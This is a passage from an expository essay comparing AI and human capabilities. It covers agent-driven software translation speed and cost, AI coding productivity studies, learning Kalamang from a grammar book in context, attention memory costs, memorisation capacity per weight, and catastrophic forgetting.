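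### Where the speed came from

The copies could work day and night, which gave them 264 hours each in eleven days, while an engineer on 40-hour weeks would have worked about 63. Working without rest made the job about four times faster. Having 64 copies instead of three engineers could have made it another 21 times faster. Together, these would cut the time by a factor of about 90, almost three times the actual speed-up of 33, from a year to eleven days.

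At most 64 copies worked at once. If all 64 had worked the whole time, each would have done about 37% as much per hour as one of Sumner's imagined engineers. If an average of 24 had been working, each would have matched an engineer. Unless the average was far below 24, most of the speed came from the copies working in parallel and without rest.

Faster writing contributed less to the project's speed than would be expected from the models' token speeds. The project used 690 million output tokens over the eleven days, or about 730 a second, which is less than Codex-Spark can write in a single stream. Spread over 64 copies, that is 11 tokens a second each, about four times the rate of an advanced typist. The copies wrote nearly 700 tokens for every line in the final translation, though a line of code might contain only ten. The rest went on reasoning, reviews, and code that later copies replaced.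 Most of the first draft was finished within nine hours, so even instant drafting would have shortened the project by only about 3%.

The fourth source of speed was the task itself. The old program already defined what the new one should do, so nobody had to consult users or agree on a design. The work could be divided by file, and the tests could check the result. Without these advantages, the 64 copies might have worked from incompatible ideas of what Bun should be. The defined task allowed the other factors to take effect but doesn't multiply them, because Sumner's estimate of a year for human engineers already assumes the same advantages.

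It also kept the share of work done by people small, which matters because of Amdahl's law. If one person had had to read all the new code at, say, 500 lines an hour, the reading alone would have taken about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work. The project would then have been hardly faster than one done by a human team.

The human estimate is the least reliable number here, because nobody tried the translation by hand. It may be too low, as The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* says that a rewrite planned for nine months can take more than two years.

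### Ordinary software work

Most programming has no finished original to copy. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a package of changes that a developer submits for colleagues to check, and it is merged when the changes are added to the product. The study uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

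The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month before the announcement and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after first using the tools, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and then kept growing with use. Two stricter methods gave average effects of adoption of 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. The researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

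Developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. But the company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Even so, developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards. That rules out a sudden collapse in quality, but this measure would not detect slower damage, such as code that nobody understands well enough to maintain.

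The company had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so He and colleagues treat their result as an upper bound for the industry. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in newer code but by only 12% in code from before 2022, and the 12% increase was not statistically significant.

A pull request is not yet a released product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, up to the releases they published. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. The table shows the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Supervised agents work alongside a developer, while autonomous agents work on a task independently and return a finished pull request.

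| Output | Autocomplete and supervised agents | With autonomous agents added |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 970% | 1,628% |
| Files changed | 238% | 290% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 145% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 77% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 39% | 53% |
| Releases | 31% | not measured |

The study's headline figure of 180% more commits comes from the right-hand column, but its figure of 30% more releases comes from the middle column, because autonomous agents cannot publish releases. Each figure adds up effects measured on different groups of developers. The figures are also averages of individual percentages, so a developer who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as one who goes from 100 to 200. Supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers but by 62% among the most active quarter. The total amount of new code therefore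 grew less than the averages suggest.

New apps became moderately more common on the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not rise. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them.

### From more code to more releases

Amdahl's law can be used to estimate how much of the work was not sped up. Autocomplete and supervised agents multiplied commits by 2.45 and releases by 1.31. If commits are a fair measure of coding speed, and developers spend the time they save on the remaining steps, then coding was about 40% of the original work. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only about 65%. Measuring coding speed by lines of code lowers that maximum to around 35%, but agents tend to write longer code for the same job, so commits are probably the better measure.

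Demirer and colleagues use a less generous model, which keeps the human effort in later steps fixed. A developer who saves an hour of coding does not spend it on reviewing. They estimate that extra code is a poor substitute for this later effort, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where 0 would mean that it could not substitute at all. Suppose that 1% more code initially raises the output of the next step by *θ*%. Unlimited code would then multiply that output by at most

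(1 − *θ*)<sup>−1/3</sup>

For *θ* = 0.5, it could gain at most 26%, whereas Amdahl's law would allow a doubling if half the work were sped up. The difference comes from whether people move to the steps that now hold up the work. Demirer recommends moving them, according to Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article from Demirer's business school. He suggests smaller coding teams and more people merging, releasing and maintaining software.

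A company can also automate the slow step. The company that He and colleagues studied automated much of its reviewing, and Sumner automated nearly all of his. Sumner had over a million automatic checks to catch what the reviewers missed. Few companies have such checks for new features, because someone first has to decide what a new feature should do. The gap between code and releases may narrow as AI tools take over more of the later steps. Some of the gap may also just be delay, since releases rose gradually after adoption.

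### What an hour of agent work costs

The Bun translation cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. If it replaced 6,240 hours of human work, that comes to about $26 an hour, not counting Sumner's own time or later repairs. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the cost of a human software engineer at $120 an hour.

That figure comes from Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, published in December 2025. Ord used data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task an AI agent can complete, based on the time a human expert would need. He divided the cost of running an agent on a task by the hours the expert would need, so an agent that costs $20 to run on a two-hour task costs $10 an hour, however quickly it finishes.

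Each agent he examined was cheapest per hour at a particular task length, where its cost ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 an hour for OpenAI's o3. Hourly costs rose steeply on longer tasks. GPT-5 cost about $10 for a 45-minute task ($13 an hour) and about $240 for a two-hour task ($120 an hour). o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half, almost three times the human rate. Agents also fail half the time on the longest tasks METR credits them with.

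Ord warns that the OpenAI prices are partly METR's estimates and may be several times too high. His data also predate Fable 5, so the dollar figures are out of date. The shape of the curve is more likely to last, because an agent that works longer without a check has more chances to go wrong and needs more tokens to recover.

The Bun translation was far longer than any task in Ord's data, yet it cost much less per hour than an engineer. A better model probably explains part of this. Sumner also divided the job into files, compiler errors and failing tests that copies of the model could finish and check separately, so no single agent had to do a year's work. Dividing a job this way doesn't have to raise its cost much, because twice as many copies working for half as long use about the same number of tokens, plus any they use to coordinate. If a job can't be divided, the buyer has to pay more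 for fast tokens or let one agent attempt a task longer than the length at which it costs least per hour.

In less favourable cases, each additional gain may cost more, even if the total cost remains small. At the company He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. At Ord's rate of $120 an hour, $856 pays for about seven hours of an engineer's time.

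## Working memory: learning a language from one grammar book

In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues tested whether a language model could learn to translate Kalamang, a language spoken by fewer than 200 people in Indonesian Papua, from a book. They put a grammar of the language, a word list and a few hundred sentences with English translations into the model's context window, then had it translate new sentences. Kalamang has almost no presence online and the model's weights stayed the same, so it had to work out nearly everything about the language from these materials.

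A linguist who did not speak Kalamang did the same task from the same materials. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) gives the scores for translating English into Kalamang as 45.8 for the model and 57.0 for the linguist. The scores use chrF, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short strings of letters a translation shares with a reference translation. The model was at a disadvantage because the grammar, at about 100,000 words, did not fit in its context window, so Tanzer and colleagues had to cut it down. According to *Cartridges* (2025), their longer extract had about 100,000 tokens and came with 375 sentence pairs.

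In February 2024 Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in a million tokens, up from 32,000 for Gemini 1.0. The whole grammar now fitted, and the score rose to 59.1. In *Our next-generation model*, Pichai and Hassabis claimed that the model learned to translate into Kalamang about as well as a person with the same materials. Slator's *Google AI Chief Touts Ultra Low Resource Machine Translation in Gemini 1.5 Pro Launch* quoted a sceptic who asked whether any of the 200 people able to judge the translations had done so.

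The sceptic had a point, because the person Google asked to rate the translations was the same non-fluent learner who had set the human score, and so was also rating his or her own work. Each direction of the test had only 50 short sentences. When Shaw and colleagues ran the test again on GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, each score was uncertain by about three points, so Gemini's two-point lead over the linguist means little. Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, even describe the result as a failure to match the human. They may have meant translation from Kalamang, since Shaw's figures cover only translation into it.

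These results are now dated, and the test has become less reliable because its materials are public. *MiniMax-01* (2025), a report on a Chinese model, notes that rival models scored higher than MiniMax's own without the grammar book in the context window, and suggests that their training data may have included Kalamang.

### Examples or explanations

Even if Gemini did match the linguist, it may not have learned in the way the announcement implied. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) separated the grammar's translated examples, about 18% of the text, from its explanations. They gave each part separately to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller version of the model. Their scores aren't comparable with the ones above because they use chrF++, which also accounts for word order.

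| Material in the window | Length in words | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Book's examples, word list, extra sentence pairs | 29,400 | 40.7 | 46.6 |
| Whole book, word list, extra sentence pairs | 113,400 | 43.7 | 46.1 |

The book's explanations added nothing to its examples for translation into English. They seemed to add 3.6 points for translation into Kalamang, but the gap shrank to 0.7 when Aycock and colleagues put the examples in a uniform format with word-by-word glosses. The researchers attributed the remaining differences to vocabulary. Scores rose as more of the test's words appeared in the context window, and the results in every setting followed this pattern closely. They also trained a small translation model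 on the book's examples for an hour on one GPU. It scored 34.2 into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the entire book.

A line fitted to so few settings can't rule out a small benefit from the explanations. But other tests also suggest that they add little. Hus and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Back to School*, tested grammar books for 16 languages. According to Shaw, the model did better without the full book in all but three, as long as it had the dictionary and the examples. For Manchu, *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) found only slight gains from grammar excerpts chosen for each sentence. GPT-4.1 scored 44.7 on Kalamang with the grammar alone, 56.7 with the examples alone and 58.2 with both.

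To test whether the models had failed to understand the rules or just had an easier source to copy from, Petty and colleagues generated pairs of artificial languages, which no model could have seen in training, and gave the model the rules but no example sentences. Each rule builds a phrase in both languages at once. For instance, a rule might pair verb followed by object in the first language with object followed by verb in the second, as when "I open the box" becomes *watashi wa hako wo akemasu* in Japanese. A translation counted as correct only if every word was right.

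GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in the autumn of 2025, was almost always right with the smallest grammars and the shortest sentences. That is a good reply to Aycock and colleagues, because the model had only rules to learn from. Accuracy dropped sharply as the grammars approached several thousand rules, about what a human language needs. Changing the word order made almost no difference. In most mistakes, the model chose the wrong word from the list, left a word untranslated or skipped it, even though the correct word was always in its context window.

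Another obstacle is working out where each rule applies, which is much of learning a language from a grammar. In *Reasoning over Grammar*, Pei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave small and medium-sized models the relevant grammar rules either as a plain list or as part of a step-by-step analysis of the sentence. For Chintang, a language with about 5,000 speakers in Nepal, the analysis raised one model's quality score, as judged by another AI model, by 23 points out of 100. The models could apply a rule once they had been shown where it applied, but the analyses showing this came from sentences whose structure was already annotated. After training on such analyses, the models could reproduce the format but filled it with errors.

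In an early test, a person got more out of the explanations than an AI system did. *Hire a Linguist!* (2024) reports that one of its authors, who knew no Manchu, translated 35 sentences in two hours and scored 20.3 on another overlap measure, BLEU, against 9.1 for a system built on a language model. Shaw and colleagues got a different result with Kanuri, a language of the Lake Chad region with nearly ten million speakers. Their linguist translated 102 sentences into Kanuri using a dictionary and a 373-page grammar, which also contained the examples. Native speakers then translated the results back into English, and a judge compared them with the work of native translators.

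The linguist scored 27 for meaning, on a scale where 100 would mean that the judge had no preference. GPT-4.1 scored 29 with the dictionary and examples, and 21 when it also had the grammar. These scores have errors of six or seven points, so they hardly differ. All three are poor, and the sentences were much harder than those in the Kalamang test. Linguists write reference grammars for other linguists, and perhaps nobody can learn to translate well from one so quickly.

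### How attention works, and what it costs

A model can use a word-list entry from 300 pages back because of attention, the mechanism by which it relates each token to the earlier ones. In every layer, the model computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. The key works as a label and the value holds the content. To process a new token, the model multiplies its query with the key of every token up to that point, which gives each of them a match score *s*. It then turns the scores into shares that add up to one. The share of token *j* is

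*w*<sub>*j*</sub> = e<sup>*s*<sub>*j*</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>*i*</sub> e<sup>*s*<sub>*i*</sub></sup>

and the output is the average of all the values, weighted by these shares. The Kalamang word for "fish" is *sor*. When the model has to translate "fish", a well-trained query matches the place where the two words stand together, and the value from that place carries *sor* forward. Distance in the text is no obstacle in principle. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units known as heads, which can look for different things.

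The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the model keeps them in memory. These are the stored numbers that slow down writing when the context is long. Take a model with the dimensions of Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers and, in each, 8 sets of keys and values with 128 numbers apiece. At 2 bytes per number, one token needs

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes

where the first 2 stands for key and value. That is 0.33 megabytes for about three quarters of a word. A million tokens need about 330 gigabytes, more than twice as much as the model's weights, which fill 140. And this is after a large saving, because the model has 64 heads per layer that share the 8 sets. With a separate set for each head, it would need 2.6 terabytes.

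Chips that together read 64 terabytes a second take 2.2 milliseconds per token to read the weights and another 5.1 to read the keys and values of a full million-token window. The second read lowers the maximum speed from about 460 tokens a second to 140. Many users can share one read of the weights, but each user's text needs its own keys and values unless several users start from the same document. The twenty or so H100s in this example have 1,600 gigabytes of memory, enough for only four users with a million tokens each.

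The computation needed to read the text initially grows even faster. The model compares each token with all the ones before it, so a text ten times as long takes about a hundred times as many comparisons. Each attention head compares 5 billion pairs for a text of 100,000 tokens and 500 billion for a million.

The jump from 32,000 tokens to a million fits the view of Genewein and colleagues that working memory grows with computing power. Since then, the advertised context window has grown much less. Google had already tested Gemini 1.5 with ten million tokens in 2024, yet *SCOUT* (May 2026) still gave a million as the standard for leading commercial models. One likely reason is cost, and another is that models don't use all of the window they already have.

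### One fact and many facts

Current models are very good at finding a single fact in a long text. Gemini 1.5 Pro could already find a planted sentence 99% of the time in texts of up to a million tokens. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) sets a somewhat harder task, in which the model must answer a question and identify the evidence in texts of up to a million characters (very roughly 250,000 tokens). At that length, Gemini 3 Flash answered 100% of the questions correctly, GPT-5 94% and the older GPT-4.1 81%. When the answer depended on two facts in different places, Gemini 3 Flash still did best, with 93%.

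Scores get worse when a task involves many facts. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 11 models at several input lengths and found that the average score fell by 23.9 percentage points between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens. The drop was largest on questions that required combining information across documents, where the open model Qwen3 Coder 480B fell from 93% to 61%. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) reports that GLM-4.6, another open model, fell from 70.9% at 128,000 tokens to 26.6% at 200,000, a length its makers said it supported.

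Some decline follows from arithmetic alone. If a model finds each fact 98% of the time, and its misses are independent, it will find both of two facts 96% of the time but all of twenty facts only 67% of the time. So a model with a near-perfect score on single facts can still fail a third of the questions that need twenty.

The attention formula suggests why length itself hurts performance. Suppose the one relevant token has a match score 10 points above all the others. Since e<sup>10</sup> is about 22,000, it receives 69% of the attention among 10,000 tokens, but only 2% among a million. The rest goes to irrelevant text. Real models have many heads and layers that can correct this, and in the best ones they evidently do, but the relevant token needs a larger lead in score as the text gets longer.

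The position of information in a text also affects how accurately models use it, even in texts no longer considered long. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, both recent open models, on texts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. Accuracy was lowest when the supporting sentence was near the middle. Agents have the additional problem that their own work fills the context window. *LOCA-bench* (2026) tested agents on tasks in environments with increasingly long descriptions. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 96% of cases at 8,000 tokens, but average accuracy across models dropped quickly as the descriptions grew.

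How well a model handles a text doesn't depend only on length. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) kept its artificial texts at 128,000 tokens and made the tasks harder in other ways. It tested models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Several did well at first, but all of their scores fell sharply as the tasks got harder. *SagaScale* (2026), a set of questions about complete novels, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed accurate as the books got longer, though most models did not. When a model could cope with the length, putting the entire novel in its context window worked better than having it search for passages.

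Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra may well hold up better, given how much GPT-5 improved on GPT-4.1. It is harder to say whether they do better than people, because human scores at these lengths are rare. A person would need more than ten hours to read 200,000 tokens and more than fifty to read a million, and would take notes and turn back to the page rather than answer from working memory.

### A token is not a chunk

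The 250,000-to-one ratio between a machine's million tokens and the four chunks of human working memory means little.

A chunk can draw on years of learning. A fluent speaker of Kalamang holds a whole phrase as one chunk, while a linguist in the first week may need a chunk for each ending. A token also draws on what the model has already learned, which is why the models in the Kalamang test needed help with only one of the two languages. But nobody knows how to convert tokens into chunks.

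Psychologists also count something as being in working memory only if the person can work with it at that moment, whereas a token can be in the context window without the model using it. Each time GPT-5 chose a wrong word from Petty's grammars, the right word was in its window too. A model can also fail to use a sentence in the middle of a text, even when the text is only a few pages long.

The context window is better compared to an open book on a desk. The linguists had the same book open, and one of them used the Kanuri grammar's table of contents to look up a few sections for each sentence. A model compares every token it writes with the entire text in milliseconds. Models can therefore consult far more text, far faster, but so far this has made them only about as good at translation as a linguist working from the same pages.

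Long context windows do not yet reliably give models the immediate grasp of relationships that Bostrom thought a larger working memory might bring. As the text grows, models' ability to combine scattered facts declines faster than their other skills. Models that reason before answering get around part of the problem as people do, by writing down what they have found so far, but these notes take up room in the same window.

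## Long-term memory: how much a model stores, and whether it can add to it

A model loses the contents of its context window when a conversation ends, unless someone saves them. The knowledge it keeps between conversations is in its weights. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on random strings and found that the models could store about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with a trillion weights could store 3.6 trillion bits, or 450 gigabytes.

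### Measuring storage with random strings

A model can give a right answer without having stored it. It can add two numbers that never appeared together in its training text, and it can guess much of an English sentence that it has never seen. To rule out this kind of inference, Morris and colleagues used random strings. They picked each token at random from a list of 2,048, so no token gives any clue to the next. A model can predict such a string better than chance only if it has stored information about that string.

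They measured storage as compression. If a model gives the correct next token a probability *p*, a code based on its predictions needs log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*) bits to record that token. A model that has stored nothing can only give every token a probability of 1/2,048, so each costs 11 bits. If training raises the probability to one half, the cost falls to one bit, and the other ten must come from the weights. Each string has 64 tokens, or 704 bits. For a set of *N* strings,

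stored bits = 704*N* − Σ log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*)

where the sum runs over every token in the set.

The models stored small sets of strings completely. With larger sets, the total amount stored levelled off, and Morris and colleagues took the highest total as each model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million weights had a capacity of 25.1 million bits, or 3.65 bits per weight, enough for about 36,000 complete strings.

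Each weight took up 16 bits, so less than a quarter of the space held recoverable information. Using 32 bits per weight raised the average amount stored only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, which suggests that the extra precision adds little storage capacity.

The largest models in this test had 20 million weights, so applying the result to a trillion weights is a large extrapolation. The result is also a lower bound, because training may not find the best possible weights. It depends on the set-up too. Morris and colleagues cite an earlier estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of around 2 bits per weight. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits per weight from a similar test that used random labels instead of random strings. A trillion weights might therefore hold between 0.8 trillion and 4 trillion bits.

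### Too little room for the training text

Even at the higher figure, a model has far too little capacity to store a copy of all its training text. One of Meta's Llama 3 models has 8 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could store about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens.

When Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with real text, the models again memorised small sets. Once the text exceeded a model's capacity, the model began to get better at predicting text it had never seen. They suggest this may be because a model without room to store each passage separately has to save space by storing what the passages have in common. With enough text, the models completed passages from their training set hardly more often than new ones, so their successes came from general knowledge of the language.

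Morris and colleagues had removed all duplicates from the text. Ordinary training data repeats famous passages many times, which is presumably why models can still quote some of them word for word. A model is much less likely to retain a fact that appears on only one obscure web page.

### Compared with human memory

Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, estimated that an adult retains about a billion bits. A trillion weights would hold 3,600 times as much. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, explains that Landauer treated memory as a telephone line from the past to the future. In the experiments he analysed, people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words and music, and took a test minutes to days later. Many tests were true-or-false or multiple-choice, so even a vague memory earned credit. Comparing their scores with those of people who had never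 seen the material corrected for guessing.

People retained about two bits of information per second of study, whatever the material. At that rate, a person awake 16 hours a day would store 2.9 billion bits over 70 years, before any later forgetting. Merkle thought the billion-bit estimate was probably right to within a factor of ten.

Estimates based on the brain's anatomy are far higher. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) studied synapses, the connections between nerve cells, in the rat hippocampus, which helps form memories. Larger synapses are stronger, and experience changes their size. Sometimes a fibre from one cell connects twice to the same branch of another. Both synapses have then had the same history of signals, so any difference in their size measures how imprecisely the brain sets it.

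In 17 such pairs, the typical variation was only 8.3% of the average size, while the sizes of all the synapses ranged over a factor of 60. With that much variation, each size has to be about 17% larger than the one below for an ideal observer to pick the right size 69% of the time. About 26 steps of 17% cover a factor of 60, and choosing among 26 sizes takes log<sub>2</sub> 26 = 4.7 bits. The group later reanalysed some of the same data with a stricter method and reported 24 sizes and between 4.1 and 4.6 bits (Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, 2024, *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*).

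A human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, according to Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold*. If human synapses are like the rats' and each stores 4.7 bits, the total is 470 trillion bits, or 59 terabytes. The article gives a total of a quadrillion bytes, 17 times as much, but its synapse count doesn't support that figure. Bartol told the magazine that a precise measurement of the whole brain was still a long way off.

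| Estimate | What it counts | Bits | A trillion weights hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer | What people retain over a lifetime | about 1 billion | 3,600 times as much |
| Bartol and colleagues, times 100 trillion synapses | Distinguishable states of all synapses | 470 trillion | less than 1% as much |

The ranking flips because the two estimates measure different things. Landauer estimated how much people could be shown to remember, as the title of his 1988 reply to a critic makes clear: *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*. The synapse figure counts the states the tissue could be in. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* points out that such a count is only an upper bound, which an observer could reach by inspecting every synapse directly. It does not measure how much a network can store and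 safely retrieve through its own signals. A trillion 16-bit weights hold 16 trillion bits by the same kind of count, so on hardware alone the brain's capacity is about 29 times larger.

The figure of 3.6 bits per weight measures something in between. It includes only information that can be detected in the model's predictions, which makes it closer to Landauer's estimate, but it comes from training designed to fill the model's memory. A model learning 36,000 strings saw each one about 57,000 times. Nobody in Landauer's experiments had that much practice, so his figure partly reflects how fast people learn. The memory researcher Paul Reber similarly told Scientific American that people store experience more slowly than they have it, so they don't run out of space.

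Retained information seems a better basis than capacity for forecasting what a machine can do, because unused capacity doesn't help it answer questions. The model still retains more than a person even if the true figure is 0.78 bits per weight and Landauer's estimate is ten times too low. But his estimate leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle, and the number of bits a mind stores is weak evidence of how well it uses them.

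Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, estimate that an adult's knowledge of English takes up only 12.5 million bits. Nearly all of that is the meanings of 40,000 words and idioms, at 300 bits each. A model with 3.5 million weights could store this much, but it would be a poor match for an adult speaker because the estimate covers only what distinguishes English from other possible languages and leaves out the machinery for using it.

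Landauer speculated that people recall facts flexibly and creatively because the brain has far more room than it needs. The text experiments suggest that limited room can help, since the models began to generalise when they ran out of it. Both ideas could be true, as one concerns recall and the other learning, but neither supports the assumption that a mind improves in proportion to how much it stores.

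### What a deployed model can keep

Companies normally stop changing a model's weights before they release it. A user can teach the model something during a conversation, but the next conversation starts from the same weights. Anything the model needs to remember has to be written down and put back into its context window. Sumner's guide served this purpose in the Bun translation.

Such notes can be more elaborate than a text file. *DYNA* (2026) describes a system that stores new information in a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts outside the model. The system can't damage the model's old knowledge, because it doesn't change the weights. People can also read and correct notes, which they can't do with weights. But the model has to find the right notes every time and then combine them, which gets harder as the context grows.

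*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tests notes and other ways for a model to keep learning when new subjects arrive, facts go out of date and an agent's work builds on earlier work. Methods that changed only the prompt adapted quickly to each new stage but did worse on later tasks. Compressing the context made the model more efficient but did little to help it learn new tasks. Distillation, which trains a model to reproduce the answers of a model given more information, built up knowledge steadily but had trouble replacing outdated facts.

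Online reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights according to feedback during use, worked best when facts changed, but it was also sensitive to errors in the feedback. So notes may be enough for storing a customer's address, but some kinds of learning seem to require changing the weights.

### When new learning overwrites old

Training a model on new text can erase knowledge its weights already store, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The same weights store many pieces of knowledge, and ordinary training adjusts them to reduce errors on the new text without accounting for what else depends on them. Brains may have a similar problem. Barrett and van Rossum (2008) note in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* that new memories automatically overwrite old ones in models of synapses with few possible strengths.

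The simplest remedy is replay, which mixes old training examples with the new ones. It works only for someone who still has the old examples, and outsiders who adapt a company's model usually don't. Another remedy, elastic weight consolidation, makes it costly to change important weights. Training then minimises

*L* + λ Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *F*<sub>*i*</sub> (*w*<sub>*i*</sub> − *w*<sub>*i*</sub>\*)<sup>2</sup>

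where *L* is the error on the new text, *w*<sub>*i*</sub>\* is the old value of weight *i*, *F*<sub>*i*</sub> is an estimate of how much the old knowledge depends on that weight, and λ sets how strongly to protect it. A high λ protects old knowledge but leaves less freedom to learn. Low-rank updates limit the damage differently. They leave the original weights alone and train a small set of additional numbers, which usually moves the model less.

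In *A Deafening Silence* (October 2026), Han, Song and Park traced much of the forgetting to the model's output embeddings. Each token has an output embedding, a list of numbers that the model's last step uses to score how likely that token is to come next. When a model trains on Korean text, many English tokens are almost never the correct next token. They found that forgetting was concentrated in the output embeddings of such rarely seen tokens, while the new learning took place elsewhere.

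The training algorithm probably explains why those numbers move so far. The usual one, Adam, divides each weight's adjustment by the typical size of its recent adjustments, so even small adjustments in a consistent direction can move a weight at nearly full speed. A one-line change to the algorithm removed 39.4% to 67.9% of the forgetting in seven of the eight settings, with models of up to 12 billion weights, without slowing new learning. Training was unstable in the eighth. Combined with replay, the change removed 79.8% of the forgetting in one test on Korean. The change has to be in place during training, since repairing the affected numbers afterwards recovered less than 5% of what was lost.

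So at least a third of the forgetting remained without replay, and a fifth remained with it. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) is more hopeful. When trained further on text from after their original cutoff date, five of its six models also got better at questions about the time before it. The paper argues that earlier work made forgetting look worse than it is by using streams of data with nothing in common. Newer web pages still mention old events and use mostly the same words, so, unlike a switch to Korean, they probably act as a natural form of replay. The two results are consistent if forgetting depends mainly on how much the new text leaves out.

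Regular retraining on the news differs greatly from learning on the job, where lessons arrive one at a time. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) tests this second kind of learning by teaching models from the Qwen3 family twenty facts in sequence. Each new fact went into weights that earlier facts had already changed. The models could use a fact to answer unfamiliar questions more reliably if they had learned it from varied examples than from repetition of the same ones. Most people can remember that a meeting has moved after hearing it once, but a model may need a person or another model to write out the news in a dozen different ways.

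A few designs change the weights during use. Test-time training adjusts a model to the material it has been given just before it answers. *CLaaS* (2026) describes a service that collects feedback on a model's actions during use, updates the weights by reinforcement learning, and replays earlier experience along with the new. The paper cites evidence that forgetting gets worse in larger models, which also have more stored knowledge to lose.

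### What learning on the job would add

A large model would have enough storage space for new long-term memories. At Landauer's estimate of two bits a second, a person retains about 14 million bits in a working year of 2,000 hours. A trillion weights could hold 250,000 such years. Written in English, at roughly one bit per character, a single year would take up about 3.8 million tokens, nearly four times the size of a million-token context window. A model could search its notes instead of rereading them all, but it would first need a cue that there was something to look for.

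Much of what an experienced employee knows isn't in any training text, such as which test fails for no good reason, which supplier is always late, and what the boss means by "soon". A model that starts afresh each day can have read every accounting textbook and still repeat yesterday's mistake with the same ledger. Lasting learning would let the model add local knowledge to its general knowledge and gain skill through practice, as people do. The gain could also spread quickly. Genewein and colleagues suggest that developers could replay many lifetimes' worth of experience to train one specialist model, then run as many copies as they need.

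However, updating a model separately for each customer would be expensive. At 16 bits per weight, each customer's copy of a trillion-weight model would fill two terabytes. The hardware also could no longer read one set of weights from memory to serve many customers at once, which is what makes tokens cheap. Low-rank updates would reduce both costs, since an update with a thousandth as many numbers as the model takes up only two gigabytes and customers could still share the original weights. Testing costs would be harder to reduce. A company can test fixed weights once before release, but weights that keep learning from customers would need repeated testing, because they could learn wrong answers from a customer who rewards them.

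## Knowledge absorbed in training: predicting the results of neuroscience experiments

Even a model that learns nothing after its release has taken in far more text during training than any person could read. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this helps with guessing how an experiment will turn out, which scientists do all the time. On average, fifteen language models picked the real result of a neuroscience study 81.4% of the time, compared with 63.4% for the 171 neuroscientists who took the same test.

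The models were versions of Galactica, Falcon, Llama 2 and Mistral, all from 2022 or 2023, so their scores are out of date. The study is still useful because experts took the same test and follow-up work examined why the models scored higher.

### Two versions of an abstract

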